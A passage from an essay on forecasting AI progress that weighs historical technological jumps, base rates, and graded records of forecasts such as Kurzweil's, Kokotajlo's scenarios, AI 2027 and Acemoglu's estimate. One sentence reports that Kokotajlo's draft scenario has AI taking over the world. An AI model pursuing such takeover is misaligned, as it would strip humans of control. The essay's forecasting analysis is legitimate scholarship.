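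Whether something counts as a jump also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships is treated as growing exponentially, the ship was about 400 years ahead of the trend. A hyperbola fitted the warships better, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve, because it went to infinity in the late 1860s. In fact, Grace recounts, the *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

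The study is better evidence about foom than about an intelligence explosion. If AI research gradually became ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Someone measuring annually would find nine extra years of progress each time, just below the study's threshold for even a small jump.

### The atomic bomb

The clearest jump in the study is in explosives. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half to twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. At the old pace of roughly two doublings in a thousand years, that increase would have taken more than 5,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress.

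Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* points out that until then, even physicists did not generally think nuclear weapons were possible. By the time they did, building one was already worth an enormous effort. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. It could not start with a small bomb and improve it, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. In a forum discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant warned against attributing the suddenness of the advance entirely to this physics, since making enough uranium and plutonium was part of the achievement. More than four-fifths of the project's money went to the two sites that produced the material, which supports that view.

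Destruction per dollar may not have jumped with the atomic bomb. In one night in March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers carrying ordinary incendiaries killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo, a toll comparable to Hiroshima's.

The politics took much longer to settle. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, twice the lead that some American officials hoped for in AI, but it could not turn its monopoly into lasting control. It had about ten bombs in 1946 and fewer than 200 when the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. A plan to put atomic energy under international control had failed by then. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, which cut the time to deliver a warhead from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Washington and Moscow did not set up a direct line for emergencies until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.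 The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) concludes from cases like this that history contains no true singularities, because new institutions eventually absorbed every shock. That conclusion is too reassuring about nuclear weapons. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a war that could have killed hundreds of millions of people, and historians can call the outcome successful adjustment only because the war did not happen. The case does show that a sudden technical advance need not bring equally rapid political change. It is weaker evidence about what a lead in AI would be worth, because an atomic bomb cannot help design the next one.

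### A rule for when history transfers

A better way to choose among these cases is to ask what set the pace of each, because that pace is a guide to AI only if the same cause still operates. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about policy in 1976. Governments had noticed that unemployment was low when inflation was high. But when they tried to lower unemployment by raising inflation, workers and firms came to expect the inflation and the pattern broke down.

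The rule does fairly well on cases whose outcome we know. In 1990 Paul David argued that computers, like the electric motor, would raise productivity once firms had reorganised around them, and a few years later they did. The delay was shorter than for electricity, but David had found the right cause. The rule also gives the right result for explosives. The energy in chemical bonds had limited every earlier bomb, but fission does not depend on it, so a forecaster in 1939 should have stopped using the old trend.

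But that forecaster could not have learned from the rule what to put in its place. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls tried to work this out from theory, and calculated that about 600 grams of uranium-235 would sustain an explosive chain reaction. A bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms. They correctly concluded that a bomb was feasible, but their estimate of the quantity was too low by a factor of about 80. Yudkowsky's method should lead us to expect results like this, in which the direction of a prediction is much more reliable than the number.

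People can also disagree about which cause matters. Computing kept getting cheaper as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes and then to transistors, because the trend depended more on engineers and money, which were still available, than on vacuum tubes. Anyone who thought it depended on vacuum tubes would have expected it to end when they were replaced. Applying the rule therefore still takes judgement, but unlike choosing by general resemblance, it leads to disputes that evidence can help to settle, such as whether a shortage of skilled designers is holding back a particular industry.

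The comparison with factory redesign applies only partly to AI. A hospital with a working records system has the same reason to wait as the owner of a steam-powered factory that still ran cheaply. But a new company has nothing to replace, and AI could ease the shortage of designers that slowed electrification.

The case for setting history aside is much stronger for invention itself. The speed of human thought limited every earlier revolution, but that limit would disappear if AI did the inventing. At Anthropic, AI does only part of it, because people still choose which ideas to pursue.

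Building chip factories and running drug trials would still take time, and a forecaster who followed the rule would estimate how long from the history of the semiconductor industry and medicine. The forecaster would take no figure from history for the speed of fully automated research, which could be high or low. No earlier technology did the inventing itself, which is a reason to stop treating the old pace as a ceiling. But it isn't evidence for any particular new pace, since ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

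### How low should the starting probability be?

A forecaster needs a starting probability even for a change without a close precedent. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) thinks this starting probability should be low, because "crazy things rarely happen". He applies this to three claims: that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

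Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he knows of no argument that refutes these claims outright. He points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, and he thinks the sceptics' best arguments show at most that the speed and scale are wrong.

He is right that the starting probability should be low, but how low depends on the reference class. If farming and industry are two transformations in 10,000 years, the chance of another in any given decade is about 0.2 percent. If only the last 300 years are relevant, with one transformation, the chance is about 3 percent. Raising the first figure to 10 percent would require evidence about 55 times as likely to appear if a transformation is coming as if it isn't. Raising the second to 10 percent would require a ratio of only about three. METR's finding at Anthropic could plausibly be strong enough for the second,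 but it is hard to believe it is strong enough for the first, because a one-off speed-up would look much the same so far.

The three claims also deserve different starting probabilities. AI already does a growing share of AI research, so further automation would continue a measurable trend. A transformation of the whole world within a few years would be unprecedented, and the economic data of 2026 show little sign of it.

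Williams's point about direction is strongest for AI's capabilities. His evidence includes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which is very hard to reconcile with the view that AI only repeats its training data. This evidence is less useful against a sceptic such as Arvind Narayanan, who already expects AI to keep improving and to transform society over decades. A trend can also stop. Passenger aircraft got faster for half a century, and in the 1960s many people in the industry expected supersonic travel to become normal. Concorde entered service in 1976 and retired in 2003, and airline passengers have travelled more slowly since. A sceptic who expects AI to level off well short of superintelligence disputes both where the trend ends and how fast it gets there.

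Still, Williams is right that sceptics who cannot rule out the three claims should take the possibility that they are true into account in public decisions. How much weight to give it depends on the probability and on the burden of the precaution. A city with a 5 percent chance of a serious flood this year should repair its sea wall but not move its population inland. Similarly, someone who gives rapid self-improvement a 5 percent chance can support making AI companies report how long each round of development takes, which is a small burden. That person would need a much higher estimate, or evidence that the danger was unusually great, to support stopping development altogether.

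## Which approach has predicted better

People who expect an intelligence explosion have recently made better predictions about what AI can do and how much AI companies earn. People who reason from past technologies were right that AI would have little effect on the whole economy by 2026, but most of their opponents expected that too. These three outcomes should be scored separately, because an AI that can prove theorems may earn very little, and AI companies can earn a lot before their customers become more productive.

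### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, which leaves four years. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept to that schedule and still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he also predicted that people would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. Nobody had created it by then, but this prediction is hard to score because a defender could answer that the necessary chips and methods already existed.

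Vinge also expected that, as a sign of the approaching singularity, machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs until only a small elite did truly productive work. AI now does much of the programming at AI companies, but most productive work still needs ordinary employees. Vinge thought that hardware levelling off would count against a singularity, but only clock speeds levelled off.

Kurzweil is easier to score because he published long lists of predictions in 1999. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed his 147 predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of them, or 86 percent, as entirely or essentially correct. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, outside volunteers rated only 42 percent of the 2009 predictions true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. Stuart Armstrong, who studied famous AI predictions at Oxford, concluded that Kurzweil had done surprisingly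 well but had assessed himself very inaccurately.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers judged 105 statements and, according to Slashdot, rated 24 percent true or weakly true and 67 percent false or weakly false, with the rest undecided. The volunteers unanimously rejected five predictions, all about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. They thought he did best in predicting that an underclass would survive and that people would use strong encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

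IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes how contentious this kind of scoring is. The volunteers disagreed most about whether computers were so common by 2019 that not having one was rarely a problem for a student, which depends on what "rarely" means. Predictions that come true late also complicate the scoring. If everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil expected, his predictions for 2019 will come true in 2039, and the singularity, which he predicted in 2005 would arrive in 2045, will arrive in 2085.

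Two of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, that most teaching and most meetings would happen remotely, came much closer to being true in 2020. This happened because of the pandemic, so it isn't evidence for his theory of accelerating technology.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

More recent forecasters have done better over shorter periods. In *What 2026 looks like*, written before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo (2021) predicted how AI would develop year by year. He expected companies to turn language models into chatbots, and a wave of hype to follow. He also predicted that by 2026 AI assistants would do useful paid work, hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly, and chips would be scarce even though companies were building factories very quickly.

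*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) breaks Kokotajlo's chapters for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions. The assessor judged 19 fully right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 out of 9 fully right for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. These totals are rough, because the assessor spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Kokotajlo seems to have predicted technology better than society, and to have slightly underestimated what AI could do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that AI mastered the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, and that the AI propaganda he feared largely did not appear.

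The story stops just before its most controversial part. Kokotajlo later explained that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he expected a singularity between 2027 and 2029. He also thought that many readers who expected such events to be decades away had found the story up to 2026 plausible. If so, the story's success as a forecast is only weak evidence for an explosion over slower change. Kokotajlo even wrote that AI would not have sped up world economic growth by 2026, just as the internet had not.

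*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo published with Eli Lifland and others in April 2025, includes the controversial prediction that AI will fully automate coding in early 2027 and become superintelligent within the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of each measured quantity with its pace in the scenario. In February they put overall progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so events a year apart in the scenario would happen about 18 months apart in reality. With more data, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to between 70 and 90 percent.

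Some individual errors were large. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, up from 72 percent, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. It also expected China to merge its AI projects, which had not happened by mid-2026, and the authors doubted that leading American companies had become as secure as the scenario assumed. Their biggest error was in predicting how much public attention AI would get, though they suspected they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

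Forecasters may be lenient when they grade themselves, but outside scoring has produced similar results. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rates 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only 4 as behind. The other 22 are still emerging or not yet testable. That is an impressive record for such a detailed scenario, but so far it covers only the build-up to the intelligence explosion, which was not due until 2027.

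### Superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of predicting events such as wars and elections, and they often start from how frequently similar events have happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and domain experts. They predicted, among other things, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three about AI test scores, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

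The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000. The true figure was about 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed much more expensive than either group predicted. These forecasters expected too little from software and too much from physical machinery, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors. The slow-diffusion view would predict this pattern, but two climate questions are not much evidence.

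AI researchers also underestimated progress in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand of them. The median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions worth a million dollars each, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. AI systems produced a computer-checked proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another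 of them.

Todd traces his errors partly to misreading test scores. A score that doubles at regular intervals might go from 2 percent to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The first few steps look like stagnation, but each is as big an advance as the later ones. He had predicted 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but models had already reached 94 percent by September. He also erred by setting many of his forecasts halfway between AI's older pace and the faster one it had followed since 2024, because the faster pace continued.

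This also explains why individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, measured over all 38 questions settled so far. Extending a trend relies on the past as much as any comparison with electricity does, but it uses the past few years of the same quantity, which has been the better reference class for AI test scores.

Todd says the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who expected events promised within six months to take six to eighteen would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. Only one of its five prominent predictions settled by August came true, the one about an Olympiad medal. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90 percent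 of code that year. Allowing Todd's extra year would help Amodei more than Musk. The ledger is a tiny sample of the most prominent claims, but it shows that Todd's "slightly" depends on how late a prediction can come true and still count.

### Revenue, adoption and growth

Nearly everyone underestimated how much money AI companies would earn. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Even the figure in *AI 2027* was too low. In that scenario, the largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast was too high, at $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

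Revenue is good evidence that customers want AI, and it counts against the prediction that demand would collapse once the novelty wore off. But it measures what customers pay, which can be more or less than what they gain.

Adoption has also been somewhat faster than expected. Most forecasters on the institute's panel thought workers would use AI for 4 percent of their tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7 percent. Yet Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

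The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known forecast of a small effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His calculation has three steps:

1. About 20 percent of work in the American economy consists of tasks that AI could affect.
2. Companies will find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of that work within ten years, which makes 4.6 percent of all work.
3. AI will cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent on average.

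Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade. The 2026 output figures don't contradict this forecast, but it runs until 2034.

The inputs to Acemoglu's forecast already look too low. Workers' use of AI passed 4.6 percent in the second year, although using AI for a task doesn't necessarily make it cheaper. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel expects AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030. If each of those hours became 14.4 percent cheaper, productivity would rise by 2.6 percent, four times Acemoglu's figure in little more than half the time. He also left out the possibility that AI would transform scientific research, because he thought it unlikely within ten years. That choice is harder to defend now that AI has begun solving famous problems and, by METR's estimate, speeding up AI research.

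Even so, a gain of 2.6 percent would be tiny compared with the growth Anthropic projects. Acemoglu's estimate could be off by a factor of four and still be much closer to the truth than a forecast of explosive economic growth by 2030.

| Forecast | AI capability | AI companies' revenue | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Open until the end of 2030 | No forecast | Productive work has not shrunk to a small elite |
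| Kurzweil, 1999, for 2019 | Mostly too early | Not scored | Not scored |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Mostly right, slightly too slow | Boom correctly expected | Right: no faster growth by 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Somewhat too fast | Too low | Main test still to come |
| Superforecasters, 2022–2026 | Much too slow | Too low | Right so far |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Probably too cautious | No forecast | Consistent so far, due in 2034 |

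### How far to trust the scores

The table contains much less independent evidence than it seems to. Someone who doubted in 2022 that language models would improve quickly would have got all four AI questions in the tournament wrong for that one reason, so the misses are not independent. The successes also involve some of the same people. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 scenario and was the lead author of *AI 2027*. Lifland commented on the outside assessment of the 2021 scenario and helped write and grade *AI 2027*.

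People also remember forecasts selectively. Williams contrasts the superforecasters' 2.3 percent with Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario to argue that the record favours people who expect superintelligence, but this compares one group's most embarrassing miss with the other's most famous success. Readers rediscovered Kokotajlo's scenario because it held up, and nobody has collected the failed scenarios from the same period. The ideal comparison would have been an equally detailed scenario from 2021 by a sceptic, which Kokotajlo had invited his critics to produce.

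Counting correct predictions also favors cautious forecasters. The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of the industry, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and scores 57 percent, with half marks for partial successes. The report notes that a forecaster could do well by always predicting that nothing unusual will happen, but nobody would learn anything from those predictions. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that assumed no change did at least as well as the individual experts, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur.

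Accuracy over three years is also not a proven guide to accuracy over thirty. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' scores on the settled questions and their views on dangers to humanity by 2100. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that the field has too few settled forecasts to judge its methods and lacks independent checks on its most influential models. They also describe two large surveys, a year apart, in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, too quick a shift for these opinions to establish a date.

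Accurate predictions of test scores do not confirm a runaway loop. Von Foerster's equation predicted population well for thirty years before it failed. Steady and accelerating progress also look much alike for the first year or two, and most of the capability results fit a forecast that the pace set in 2024 would continue. Todd thought he had given too little weight to further acceleration, but his main error was doubting that the existing trend would last.

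Few people have made dated predictions about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) was a pilot survey of only eight experts and ten superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked a larger panel about the same process, so its forecasts will eventually allow a better test.

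### Forecasts that could settle the disagreement

Experts still expect much slower change than *AI 2027* predicts. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming most of the panel agrees this has happened by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

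The panel had already raised its expectations for AI. On average, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of mattering about as much as electricity by 2040, 24 percent as much as agriculture, and 11 percent as much as the rise of humans. Superforecasters had raised their expectations since 2025 by about twice as much as experts, an appropriate response to having underestimated AI.

Even so, the panel's short-term forecasts soon looked outdated. In April and early May, experts expected METR's time horizon, measured at 80 percent success, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The next milestone is eight hours, which the median superforecaster expects by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. Reaching it sooner would be another success for trend extrapolation, but would not by itself be evidence of a runaway.

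Some other forecasts on record would do more to separate the models:

- **2027 to 2029:** According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, if progress continues at 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the leading AI company will by mid-2027 prefer losing its human software engineers to giving up AI for coding. In February, Kokotajlo expected about one year, and Lifland about two, between the full automation of coding and superintelligence.
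- **2030:** Anthropic's projection of $44 trillion in American output falls due, and Vinge's window closes.
- **2030:** The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.
- **2034:** Acemoglu's ten years end, with a predicted productivity gain of 0.66 percent.
- **2040:** Jones and Tonetti expect automation to have raised output only 4 percent above its path without any acceleration.

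The gap between automated coding and superintelligence is the most revealing test. If AI takes over coding in 2027 but AI research still hasn't become dramatically faster by 2032, the forecasters will have been right about automation but wrong about the explosion. If superintelligence follows in one or two years, people who expected the growing difficulty of finding new ideas to outpace AI's ability to find them will have been wrong, even if hospitals and factories have barely changed.

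Politics could spoil this test. The dates in the *Q2.5* update apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. That condition is reasonable, since the update forecasts technology rather than legislation, but it means almost any new regulation could excuse a missed date. Its authors could prevent this by stating now how many months of delay they would expect from a particular measure, such as a six-month pause or a limit on the computing power available for training.
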